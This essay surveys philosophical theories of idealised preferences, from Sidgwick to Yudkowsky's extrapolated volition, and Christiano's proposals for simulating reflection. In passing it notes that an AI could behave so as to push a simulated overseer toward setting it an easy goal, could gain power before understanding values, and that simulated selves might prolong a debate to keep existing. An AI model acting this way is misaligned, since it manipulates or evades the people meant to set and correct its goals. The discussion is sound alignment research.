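# Idealising a person's values by giving them more time to think

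## Actual and idealised preferences

To idealise a person's values is to work out what that person would want if they knew more, reasoned better or had thought for longer, and to treat the answer as a guide to what they should want now. Philosophers use this idea in theories of well-being, which concern what makes a person's life go well for them, and in theories of practical reasons, which concern what counts in favour of an action. Henry Sidgwick stated it carefully in the nineteenth century. Writers on artificial intelligence also use it when they ask what a very powerful machine should do for people whose instructions may be based on mistakes.

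A person's actual preferences are what they want now, given their beliefs and the thinking they have done so far. Their idealised preferences are what they would want after an idealisation procedure, a specified way of improving their thinking.

### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the gap between actual and idealised preferences with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The helper might also let him open the wrong box so that he learns to choose more carefully. But in Yudkowsky's view, giving Fred box A merely because he asked for it would not help him.

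Fred wants box A only as a means, because he believes it will get him the diamond. Suppose he wants the diamond for its own sake, so that having it is one of his final values. Then box A is his actual preference and box B is his idealised preference. Only his belief about which box has the diamond changes between the two, while his final value stays the same. Yudkowsky calls the actual choice a decision and the idealised preference a volition, and he remarks that in such a simple case people just say that Fred wants box B.

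He also gives four descriptions of what goes wrong if Fred gets box A: Fred is disappointed and would have been happier with box B; he will look back and wish he had chosen otherwise; he wanted whichever box held the diamond; and he would have chosen box B had he known where the diamond was. All four are true in the example, so it makes no difference which one a helper goes by. In other cases, only some of them are true. Suppose the helper gives Fred box A together with a pill that makes him delighted with empty boxes. Fred feels no disappointment or regret, but he still has not got the diamond he wanted, and he would still have chosen box B had he known the facts. Philosophers who idealise build on what Fred would have chosen had he known.

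### Changes of mind that do not correct a means

The box case is persuasive partly because so little in it changes. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives similar examples, such as a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison. The person changes what they want in order to serve an aim they already had. People also change their minds in ways that do not fit this pattern.

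Self-knowledge can change what a person wants. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. This is a rationalisation, and his real motive is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. With less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The improved Fred need not have learnt anything new about the effects of the killing. He has learnt that his wish came from hatred, and he drops it because his rule against killing out of hatred outranks the feeling, and somebody had to decide on that ranking.

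Philosophical argument can change even a person's final values. Suppose a woman thinks that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. She then learns that, on this view, adding people whose torment is slightly milder improves a world of tormented people. She stops valuing the average and comes to value the total instead. She had wanted a high average for its own sake, not because of an error about means, and she may have known how to achieve it.

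Her change of mind is a step towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a stable state in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. Her principle clashed with her judgements, and she revised the principle. She could instead have decided that the world of milder torment really is the better one. A person who goes on adjusting principles and judgements to each other may eventually reach equilibrium. This can require a great deal of thought but no new facts about the world.

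Preferences may also run in a circle. Someone prefers a landscape to a portrait, the portrait to a still life, and the still life to the landscape. If she owns the still life, she will pay a little to swap it for the portrait, a little more to swap the portrait for the landscape, and a little more again to get the still life back, which leaves her with the same picture and less money. If she thought it over, she would presumably drop one of the three preferences. But dropping any one of them would leave a consistent ranking, each with a different picture at the top, so she cannot choose which to drop on grounds of consistency alone.

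In the poison example the aim is fixed, so the correction can be measured against it. In the examples of Steve, the averages and the pictures, further thinking changes the aim or has to supply one, so anyone who calls the result an improvement needs a further reason for saying so.

### Evidence of a person's good, or what makes it good

People who accept that idealised preferences matter can still disagree about why. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it. The desire they would have after tasting it may be evidence of what is good for them, where that good does not depend on the desire. Perhaps what is good for people is pleasure, for example, and the desire is a sign that pineapple would please them. Alternatively, pineapple may be good for this person simply because they would want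 it if they knew what it was like. In Sobel's terms, the desire merely tracks what is good for the person on the first view and grounds it on the second.

Idealising subjectivism holds that a thing is valuable in itself for a given person if and only if, and because, that person would value it after an idealisation procedure. Valuing here includes desires, judgements, commitments and plans. The "because" is essential. If friendship were good for everyone as a plain fact, and anybody with full information would see this and want friends, the "if and only if" would be true of friendship. Idealising subjectivism would still be false, because the value of friendship would explain why people wanted it, not the other way round.

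Whether idealised preferences are evidence of what is good or constitute it affects how an idealised self could be wrong. If they are evidence, more thinking is like a better instrument, and even a very thoughtful person may get the answer wrong. If they constitute the good, there is no separate answer to get wrong, and what is good depends entirely on the choice of procedure. Yudkowsky jokes that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and call the result Fred's volition. A subjectivist has to rule out the plant without appealing to independent facts about value. Sobel was replying to David Enoch, who had argued that subjectivists have no good reason to idealise.

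### What the improved person has

Philosophers have described the improved person in different ways. Sobel traces the project to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for itself, leaving morality aside, that option does more for their well-being. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, worked out what such acquaintance would have to include. He began from Hobbes's claim that whatever a man desires he calls good, and objected that people desire champagne even when they know it will disagree with them. More knowledge would not help them, because they already foresee the bad effects but do not feel them vividly enough in advance.

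Sidgwick arrives at a definition on which a person's good on the whole is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and fully realised those consequences in imagination. The definition includes "now" because some conduct alters people so that they come to desire less than they might have had. Sidgwick did not accept that a man who lives and dies like "a contented pig" must have chosen well just because he never regrets it. The pill that reconciles Fred to empty boxes is another example. Sidgwick thought the definition intelligible, and he noted that it involves only facts about what someone would want, with no separate judgement of value. But he did not adopt it, and found it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

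John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), adopted the definition and applied it to whole plans of life. His improved person has all the relevant facts, makes no errors of reasoning and is not mistaken about what they really want. Rawls also recommends looking into where one's desires came from. An aversion that a child picked up through an accidental association, or a craving left over from severe deprivation, may weaken once the person sees its origin.

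Rawls credits those remarks to Richard Brandt, who in 1979 turned the inspection of desires into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) describes a person who repeatedly and vividly pictures every item of information that could affect a desire in the relevant way, drawing on the science of their day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. In the wording that Murphy (1999) quotes, a desire is irrational if it cannot survive this procedure. Brandt idealises the person less than Sidgwick does, whose person forecasts perfectly. Someone could complete Brandt's procedure and still be wrong about something that science has yet to discover.

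In 1986, Peter Railton proposed a still more demanding idealisation. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) reproduces his definition, in which a person A becomes A+ by acquiring "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about their own constitution, circumstances and history. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. What A+ wants for themselves does not count, because the improvement itself changes what is worth wanting. For example, it may be that A should look things up, even though A+ has no need to. In *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an uneducated labourer whose improved self has learnt mathematics and longs to work on hard problems. That longing has little to do with a good life for the labourer.

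Philosophers call Railton's improved person an ideal adviser, a better version of a person whose wishes for the actual person determine what is good for that person. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, and would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. One may wonder why an adviser should be kind, but Shemmer points out that requiring benevolence would make the definition circular, because being benevolent means aiming at a person's good.

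Michael Smith applied the advice model to reasons for action. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, contrasts it with an "example model", on which people have reason to do what they would be moved to do if they were rational. According to Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Smith agrees with Bernard Williams that a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. But Smith adds that correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, and he holds that rational creatures who did this would end up wanting the same things. Hills doubts that rationality requires so much, since someone may be fond of greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas, each for its own sake, without making an error by not loving dogs in general.

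Richard Arneson's account is more explicit than most of these about the amount of thinking involved. In papers from 1990, which Voorhoeve discusses in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, he equates welfare with the satisfaction of the preferences a person would have on their own behalf after "ideally extended deliberation", in a calm mood, with full pertinent information and no mistakes in reasoning.

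### Yudkowsky's formula

Extrapolated volition belongs to the same family, although Yudkowsky had an engineering purpose, which was to say what the first goal of a superintelligent AI should be. He describes humanity's volition, in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would wish for if we knew more, could think faster and were "more the people we wished we were", and if we had also "grown up farther together".

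The formula changes a person in four ways. More knowledge corrects Fred's belief about the boxes. Faster thinking lets him think more about a problem he already faces. Becoming more the person he wishes he were removes his hatred of Steve, which he wants to be rid of. Growing up farther together has him develop among other people. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person Fred would become by making all his decisions alone in a padded cell, partly because real people do not develop that way and partly because social life can make them nicer.

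The remaining clauses cover how to use the results. The AI should leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made. Where people's wishes conflict, it should weigh how strong and settled each wish is as well as how many people share it, so a firm, clear preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak and confused preference of 60%. People's own wishes also determine which of their desires the extrapolation takes into account, and the process may rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

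The change considered here is more thought, which differs from more knowledge because a person can think for longer without learning any new facts about the world. The two are easily confused because both can lead Fred to a better choice. The older definitions mostly treat the thinking as complete. Sidgwick's chooser has already foreseen and imagined everything, and A+ has no cognitive limits. Yudkowsky's clause describes someone who is still thinking, so anyone who applies it has to say how much thinking the person does and what happens to them in the meantime.

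## What thinking faster changes in a person

Yudkowsky explains "thought faster" with the example of someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. If they spent an extra week on the problem, they would see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and they would prefer it. In this example, the person benefits from thinking for longer at their ordinary speed.

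Yudkowsky uses "think faster" to include thinking smarter, such as through straightforward changes that let a person's existing mental processes use more computing power or more neurons. He adds that the harder the result would be for the present person to understand, the more distant it is from them.

Later statements of the theory emphasise arguments. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky wrote for, asks what a person would want if they had time to consider more arguments, "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". A companion entry, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, asks what people would want if they could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments. These demands are very different, because an extra afternoon is enough to consider more arguments, but no finite amount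 of time is sure to be enough to consider all of them.

### Four changes under one phrase

Suppose Fred is trying to solve the banana problem. With a higher clock speed, he would have the same thoughts he would have had anyway, but get through a week of them in a minute. With more subjective time, meaning the amount of thinking as he experiences it, he might think for a week instead of stopping after an hour. With more capacity, he might have a memory that holds forty arrangements of rope at once, or a hundred copies of himself who each try a different one. Or he might reason differently, for instance by working backwards from the banana instead of starting from the ropes.

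The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly divides greater-than-human intelligence into kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, a "speed superintelligence" does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice at any speed. In a piece for Edge, Bostrom suggests that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter more than processing power and memory. He is interested in what a superintelligence could get done in the world, where finishing sooner is an advantage in itself, so he has little reason to separate speed from subjective time. The separation matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what Fred would prefer after more thought.

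Copies of a thinker are also a poor substitute for a longer train of thought. Wilks (2019) doubted that speed as such makes a program more intelligent, and remarked that enough parallel processing can always supply more speed. The reading guide gives a reason to doubt this last claim. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Reflection often resembles this search. If Fred's second thought is a reply to his first, a hundred copies of Fred who start together must each have the first thought before the second. Copies help more with a job that divides into parts, such as testing rope arrangements. A group of different people has the further advantage that its members bring different knowledge, while copies of Fred all start with the same knowledge.

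Wilks gave more weight to a large memory with reliable retrieval, which Yudkowsky's phrase "more computing power" may or may not include. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as the person would. The economist Robin Hanson explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that more processors would let an emulation run faster. They would not by themselves make it remember more or search more widely, and somebody would have to change the program to do that. Similarly, somebody who gives Fred more neurons has to decide what to connect them to. These choices affect what sort of thinker Fred becomes, and the word "straightforward" does not specify how to make them.

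### Counting steps

A simple model separates the four changes. Treat a person as a state that changes in small steps. The state includes everything in their mind that affects what they do next: beliefs, wants, memories, moods. Call the state after k steps xₖ, and call whatever reaches the person from outside at that step uₖ. Then

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ),

where f is the rule by which this particular person gets from one moment to the next. Brains do not really tick, but one can make the steps as short as one likes.

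If the person takes s steps a second for T seconds, they take

n = sT

steps altogether. A higher clock speed raises s. More subjective time raises n. More capacity enlarges what a state can hold, which in practice means altering f as well, and a different way of reasoning is a change in f.

Suppose Fred thinks about the same problem twice, once at normal speed for a week and once at ten thousand times normal speed for about a minute. He starts in the same state both times and receives the same input at each step. Because the same f acts on the same state and input, his first new state is the same in both runs, and so is every later one. He ends up with the same preferences, but much sooner in the fast run. If chance plays a part in the steps, the two runs may end differently, but each possible ending has the same probability in both runs. With the same inputs, then, speed affects what a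 person ends up wanting only through n, so a very slow Fred with enough time would do just as well.

A year lasts about 31.6 million seconds, so a person thinking at a million times normal speed would experience a year in about 32 seconds and a thousand years in about 8.8 hours.

| Speed, relative to a normal brain | A subjective week takes | A subjective year takes | A thousand subjective years take |
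|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 minutes | 8.8 hours | 1 year |
| 10,000 times | 1 minute | 53 minutes | 37 days |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.6 seconds | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |

Bostrom's figures agree with these. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), he writes that an emulation sped up a million times could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, and that one sped up ten thousand times could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at the slower of these speeds is about four and a half subjective years, a normal length for a PhD.

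### Deadlines and slow company

Speed itself matters when something outside the thinker limits the time available. If Fred must choose a box within a minute, thinking ten thousand times faster gives him about a week's worth of thought instead of a minute's. An adviser who takes a thousand years at normal speed to work out what is good for Fred will be too late to help him, even if the answer is sound.

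Speed also matters when the outside world sets the timing of a person's inputs. The comparison between Fred's two runs assumed that he received the same input at each step, but events around him do not speed up when he does. Bostrom imagines a mind running at ten thousand times normal speed that watches a friend drop a teacup. The cup seems to fall for several hours, which gives the watcher time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A one-metre fall takes a little under half a second, so it would actually seem to last about an hour and a quarter.)

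Conversation with people who think at normal speed becomes almost impossible. At a thousand times normal speed, Fred would wait nearly three hours for a friend's ten-second reply, and at a million times he would wait about 116 days. At such speeds he would be almost as isolated as in the padded cell that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. For him to have "thought faster" and also "grown up farther together" with others, his companions must speed up too, so the procedure has to work out their thinking as well as his.

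The same goes for anything a person can learn only by waiting for things to happen. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, mentions Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it up. Kelly is concerned with progress in general, but slow processes can also limit how quickly a person learns what they prefer. Someone who wonders whether they would like to live by the sea can spend a subjective century imagining it in an hour and still not have spent a winter there. They could be given a simulated winter, but what they learned would depend on how good the simulation was.

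A gap in speed also makes it harder for the person whose values are at stake to monitor the thinking. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, argues that growing gaps between the speed of computation and the speed of human life make it harder for people to control fast processes and set goals for them. If the actual Fred looks away for one minute while his idealised self runs at a million times normal speed, the idealised Fred will have done nearly two more years of thinking. The actual Fred could ask for pauses, and by the argument about steps, the idealised Fred would lose nothing, because stopping the clock does not change the next state.

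### Better plans and changed aims

In the banana example, more steps improve Fred's plan. He wants the banana, and the extra week lets him try more ways of reaching it. As with the diamond, his aim doesn't change, and he can check the new plan against it.

In a harder case from Arbital, you want revenge on the Capulet family, but you could be talked out of it if someone discussed with you at length how revenge affects civilisations in the long run. The entry uses this to illustrate having more time for moral arguments, and leaves open why you wanted revenge. You may have wanted to deter the Capulets from further killings. In that case, the talk corrects a mistake about means by showing you that revenge leads to more killing. The example is then much like the banana, except that you also learnt something about history as well as thinking for longer.

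But you may have wanted the Capulets to suffer for what they did, whatever the consequences. Then the facts about civilisations do not show that revenge will fail to get you what you want. You may still want revenge for its own sake but decide that peace matters more, or you may stop wanting it. If you stop, a final value has changed, and you cannot check the new one against the old as Fred checks his plan against the banana. Your earlier self would say you had lost your nerve and your later self would say you had seen sense, and the number of steps between them does not help to decide who is right.

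A person who thinks for a long time may also have a change of heart without being persuaded by an argument. Anger is part of the person's state, and it may fade. According to Macmillan's *Stability or Change?*, from a psychology textbook, anger, anxiety and depression distort people's decisions less as they get older. A Montague who gives up revenge at seventy may have found a good reason to, or may just have calmed down. Someone with nothing to do but think about the Capulets for a subjective year could instead rehearse the grievance until it is the most settled thing about them.

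Arbital's condition about "hacking my brain" addresses a related danger. The entry points out that a person's mind might be changed by patterns of rotating spirals that exploit some weakness in the brain. It says the person's own standards should separate valid arguments from whatever merely changes their mind. In the model, f responds to both good and bad arguments, so giving Fred more steps gives him more good arguments but also more chances to meet a bad one that works on him. Whether he gains on balance depends on how often he makes errors and how often he catches them.

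### The same person, only longer

Yudkowsky's formula gives Fred more time to think by keeping the rule f as it is and letting n grow. Over a week, this adds almost nothing but time, but over a thousand years it adds more, because a rule that was faithful to Fred would have him forget things, get bored, grow old and die.

Memory causes trouble early on. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, pointed out to Hanson that people can hold only about seven spoken items in mind at once, and perhaps three or four images. Rutt thought that a mind with room for a hundred would be different in kind from any human one. Hanson replied that people already extend their memories with written records and recordings. Both points seem right, but they apply to different tasks. With a notebook and enough time, Fred can check a thousand-line proof one line at a time. But Sidgwick's definition requires a person to fully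 imagine the consequences of every course open to them. By the time Fred has vividly imagined his fiftieth possible life, he will no longer remember how the first one felt, and his notes will record only that he liked it. More time won't solve this. He needs more capacity, and nobody knows whether a Fred who could feel fifty lives at once would care about the same things.

A person left with one question for a century would get bored and stop working on it long before the end. The procedure could take away Fred's boredom, but boredom helps people tell what is worth their time, so a Fred who never tired of moral philosophy might well rate it too highly. If the procedure leaves him able to get bored, it has to give him other things to do, and then his hobbies and friends will shape the result along with his arguments. Fred would be easier to run in isolation, but prolonged isolation also changes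 people.

Ageing also changes how people think. The Macmillan textbook distinguishes fluid intelligence, which is quick abstract reasoning about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. Fluid intelligence declines from the twenties and thirties, slowly until about 75 and faster after 85, while crystallised intelligence grows into old age. In a mailing-list post, Bradbury (2000) cites a finding that people lose about 10% of the neurons in the neocortex between the ages of 20 and 90, and extrapolates this to a loss of about half by the age of 400. The extrapolation is rough, but people who ask what Fred would want after four hundred years of thought mean a Fred without that loss.

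So the procedure has to leave out cell ageing and hold Fred's brain at some age. An MIT account of online tests by Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine, with data from nearly 3 million people, suggests that the choice of age is not obvious. Germine found that people get better at recognising faces until their early thirties, which did not fit the theory that fluid intelligence peaks in late adolescence. If different abilities peak at different ages, there may be no age at which Fred is at his best in everything. Somebody has to choose between a twenty-year-old's quickness and a sixty-year-old's knowledge and calmer temper.

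Hanson thinks an emulated mind would decline even without cell ageing. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a future economy of brain emulations, rests partly on the hypothesis that systems which adapt to their circumstances become more fragile and harder to adapt again. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he puts an emulation's useful career at perhaps a subjective century, after which it must retire to a slower speed. Later, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recalled guessing that emulations would need replacing after a few subjective centuries with copies of fresh scans of young humans. On the shorter estimate, a mind running at a million times normal speed would reach the end of its useful career within an hour and spend most of Bostrom's thousand-year working day past that point.

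The evidence for this is mostly analogy. Hanson sees the same tendency in software, firms, product designs and animal brains. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disputed the software case and asked whether the minds of immortal people would really grow old. He argued that the Linux operating system has had decades of heavy revision and is now far more flexible than when it began. Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?* that people can easily add to a system's content but cannot change its architecture without disturbing the rest. The architecture becomes harder to change as the system builds more content on it. In his view, Linux lasted because its core architecture still suited the job.

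This answer makes the hypothesis more plausible but also weaker, because a mind could then keep learning for a very long time as long as its basic ways of thinking still suited its problems. An unnamed commenter on one of Hanson's Overcoming Bias posts objected that ageing cells cause mental decline in humans, just as they cause decline in muscle and liver, and that before this decline people improve for decades while taking on one new task after another. Hanson thought it far from obvious that ageing cells explain all of the decline. Studying existing humans cannot settle the question, because everyone with eighty years of experience also has an eighty-year-old brain.

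Neither of Hanson's remedies would help someone who wants to idealise Fred. Retiring him to a slower speed only makes each step take longer, so he would be just as rigid after the same number of steps. Replacing him with a fresh scan of his younger self restores his flexibility but discards the thinking he has done since. Hanson also guessed that people would eventually learn to redesign brains substantially, but a redesigned Fred would reason by a different f, so he would no longer be the same person with more time.

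Suppose that after three hundred subjective years, new arguments no longer move Fred and his principles fit his judgements about cases. If Hanson is even partly right, it is hard to tell what this means. Fred may have reached reflective equilibrium, or he may have built so much on his early convictions that he can no longer revise them. In the second case, the arguments he met in his first century counted for more than better ones he met in his third.

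## Ways to simulate a person thinking for longer

Fred will not live for a thousand years, so anyone who wants to know what he would prefer after thinking for that long needs another way to find out. Most of the proposed methods come from people who work on AI, because they wanted to state a goal precisely enough to give it to a machine. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed both simulating a single person who thinks for as long as he likes and simulating many copies who each think for a few days and consult one another.

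### One long run

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) builds on Bostrom's idea of "indirect normativity", which means telling a machine how to find out what it should aim at instead of telling it what to aim at. In Christiano's version, the machine should aim at whatever one particular person would decide on after reflection.

Suppose that person is Fred. *Superintelligence 21*, another of the reading group's guides to Bostrom's book, summarises the construction. It begins with a very detailed record of the real Fred. The virtual Fred is, by definition, the simplest system that would match this record. He has a great deal of computing power and can make virtual copies of himself, and in the end he reports his value function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. If H is the simplest program that matches the record, and E is the environment in which virtual Fred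 does his thinking, then the AI's goal is

U = the scoring rule that H reports in E.

This settles what U is even if nobody ever runs H.

H might not be a faithful copy of Fred. A long record of Fred's behaviour rules out most wrong programs, because a crude copy would soon predict something he did not do. But two programs could both fit everything Fred has ever done and still behave differently in their third century in E, because no record covers anyone who has been thinking for that long.

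Virtual Fred's computer is also a danger to him. If he searches every possible argument for the most convincing one, he may find one that is convincing but false. He might also use the computer to examine the AI that is waiting for his answer. The AI's behaviour could then influence that answer, so an AI that prefers an easy goal would have a reason to behave in whatever way leads him to set one. The designers could stop him from examining the AI, but they would then be hiding something about his situation that he might reasonably want to know.

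Another worry is that someone alone with an enormous computer is very unlike any real person, and may reach conclusions that no real person would. A later variant therefore uses a chain of people living in the real world under an AI's protection, each of whom hands the decision on to someone slightly further along. The AI then has to predict only people much like those it knows. But if people at the far end discover an early mistake, they may keep quiet about it, because correcting it would change the history that led to them, and they would never have existed.

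Christiano claimed that his 2012 design was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

### Acting on an answer nobody has worked out

Christiano's definition may seem useless as a goal for a machine because nobody can compute it. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly.

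People can still make decisions that depend on such a number. The prime number theorem implies that only about one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers below that limit is prime. Suppose someone offers you either a pound for every prime below the limit or a pound for every thousandth number. The second offer pays more, and you can know this without counting a single prime.

An AI could treat Fred's final report in the same way. It does not know which scoring rule he would report, but it can list some candidates U₁, U₂ and so on, give them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and choose the action a with the highest expected score:

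E[U(a)] = p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + …

Suppose Fred asks the AI to clear an ancient wood on his land so that he can build a house. The AI thinks it 70% likely that after long reflection he would approve, and 30% likely that he would be appalled. Clearing the wood now scores 10 if he would approve and −100 if he would be appalled, so its expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. Waiting a year scores 9 if he would approve, because the house comes late, and 0 if he would be appalled. Its expected score is 6.3, so the AI waits.

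The AI can use the year to improve its guess. It might question Fred, study people who spent decades thinking about similar choices, or simulate Fred for a subjective month. *Superintelligence 21* describes this general pattern, in which the AI pursues its implicit goals as well as it currently understands them and has a motive to learn more about them.

The calculation depends on putting the scores of two possible Freds on one scale. The −100 implies that one Fred's horror at losing the wood is ten times as large as the other's pleasure in the house, but neither Fred has made that comparison. Somebody also has to decide whether virtual Fred should score worlds or actions. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* considers both a score U(w) for a whole world and a score U′(a) for an action, but does not settle whether the second can replace the first. Scoring actions lets Fred take his own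 attitude to risk into account, whereas if he scores worlds, the designers have already decided that the AI should deal with risk by averaging.

An AI's skills may also be uneven. It might be very good at acquiring money and influence but very bad at reasoning about an imaginary man in a room. It would then be powerful enough to act on Fred's values long before it had much idea what they were.

### Many short runs

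In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano defines a person's considered judgement without having anyone think for more than a few days at a time. In the definition, a person called Fred has a few days to answer a question. He can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. He can also ask an oracle any other question and immediately get his considered judgement about it, which is the answer he would have given if he had started with that question and gone through the same process.

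Christiano later named this kind of arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans consulting HCH*, a man called Hugh consults a machine that perfectly imitates how he would answer if he had the machine. In effect, he consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Write J(Q) for the oracle's answer to a question Q, and R(Q, J) for the answer that Fred reaches after a few days with the oracle's help. The oracle gives Fred's considered judgement if

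J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every question Q.

For example, suppose Fred is asked whether White can force a win from some chess position. He lists White's possible moves and asks the oracle whether White wins after each of them. If the answer is yes for at least one move, he answers yes. The copies below him do the same for Black's replies, and so on down to checkmate, where the answer is obvious. No copy needs to be good at chess for Fred's answer to be correct. Fred can handle a long calculation similarly, by doing one step and asking the oracle for the result of the rest.

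Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one J satisfies the equation if the oracle can answer at random, but more than one may. If Fred asks "What will you answer to this question?" and repeats whatever he hears, every answer is consistent. Christiano notes that a chess position that can recur might likewise receive any verdict. He also considers an answer that spreads like a virus because everyone who reads it gives the same answer to whatever they were asked. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely because Fred can answer some questions without help. If careful scrutiny could not catch such failures, he would restrict the oracle to chains of questions that end.

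Christiano says that a person whose oracle satisfies the equation has reached reflective equilibrium. Here, reflective equilibrium means only that the answers are consistent with one another, since no copy of Fred has spent more than a few days revising anything.

The answers may not be wise. Christiano admits that a four-year-old with such an oracle would still have nothing sensible to say about political economy, because the child would not think to ask "How should I approach this question?" and could not use the reply. He hopes that adults are past some threshold, so that they know which questions to ask and can use the answers. This seems right for chess, where an adult can carry out the procedure even though a small child can't. But ethics has no equivalent of checkmate to show whether the procedure worked, and an adult may fail to think of a question that would seem as obvious to a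 wiser mind as the child's missing question seems to us.

### One thousand years or 365,000 days

A thousand years is about 365,000 days, so one Fred who thinks for a thousand years does as much thinking as 365,000 Freds who think for a day each. In the step model, both arrangements use n steps in total. But the single Fred goes from x₀ to xₙ, while each copy starts at x₀ and stops after n/365,000 steps.

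If each copy of Fred consults ten others, six levels contain 111,111 copies and seven contain over a million. So 365,000 copies fit within seven levels, and the answer at the top depends on a chain of thought at most a week long.

A week may be plenty when a question can be split into separate parts. If Fred wants to know where to live, a thousand copies of him can look into each of 365 towns, with one checking rents, another trains and another schools, while the copies above them compare the reports. He would probably get a better answer than he could reach alone in several years.

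The Montague who wants revenge on the Capulets has a question that is harder to divide among copies. One copy can study the history of feuds and another can consider what his dead relatives would have wanted, but every copy starts the day with the same anger, including the one who reads the reports. If his anger has to cool slowly before he changes his mind, 365,000 days in parallel give it only one day to cool. Fred's winter by the sea can't be divided into ninety separate days either, because part of what he would learn is how he feels about the place in February after living there since December.

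The copies could instead work in turn, each leaving notes for the next. The chain of thought would then be a thousand years long, but each copy would know the earlier thinking only from the notes. A later copy might need his whole day to read them. He can learn from the notes that an argument persuaded his predecessors, but he may have to follow it himself to be persuaded.

Short runs avoid several problems of the long one. Nobody gets old or bored, and Hanson's worry about minds becoming less flexible with use doesn't arise, because each copy is fresh. The actual Fred could also review any copy's work and expect to understand it. But the copies share every blind spot that Fred had at x₀, so a thousand of them may all confirm the same mistake. *Implementing our considered judgment* compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where a check is worth making only if it removes more errors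 than it adds. Christiano's intuition is that a careful person could remove errors faster than they appeared, but he offers no measurement. People who call HCH a stand-in for a person thinking for a very long time rely on that intuition, and on the hope that the important questions can be divided well into smaller ones.

### A parliament of one person's selves

A long simulation has to start from the person at a particular point in their life. Sobel argued in 1994 that the same person at twenty and at sixty, fully informed at both ages, may give conflicting advice, and that it seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them. He also argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's ability to judge another fairly. The idealised person would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories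 at the end. Sobel doubted that this would work, because suddenly remembering a life as a monk may be nothing like having been one, and the process might drive the person mad.

A third design adapts Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which different points of view send delegates. It simulates many versions of Fred, who start from different times in his life and develop along different paths. Some of them join a parliament, where they vote on what the actual Fred should do and can trade votes.

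Trading votes lets members give more weight to what they care about most. Suppose a sailor Fred strongly wants to move to the coast and mildly favours revenge, while a monk Fred strongly wants to forgive the Capulets and mildly prefers to stay inland. A third Fred moderately opposes both moving and forgiving. In separate votes, both proposals lose two to one. If the sailor and the monk agree to vote for each other's proposals, both pass, and each gives up a mild preference to get what he strongly wants.

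The parliament gives conflicting Freds a way to reach a decision, and nobody has to live several lives and forget them. But no member has lived all the lives he votes on, so a Fred who became a sailor may misjudge life in a monastery. The members may also have motives of their own. One might prolong the debate because he exists only while it lasts, and another might vote for whatever would make the actual Fred most like himself. If most of the simulated paths would drive Fred mad, a parliament drawn at random would have a mad majority, while members chosen deliberately would reflect the views of whoever chose them.

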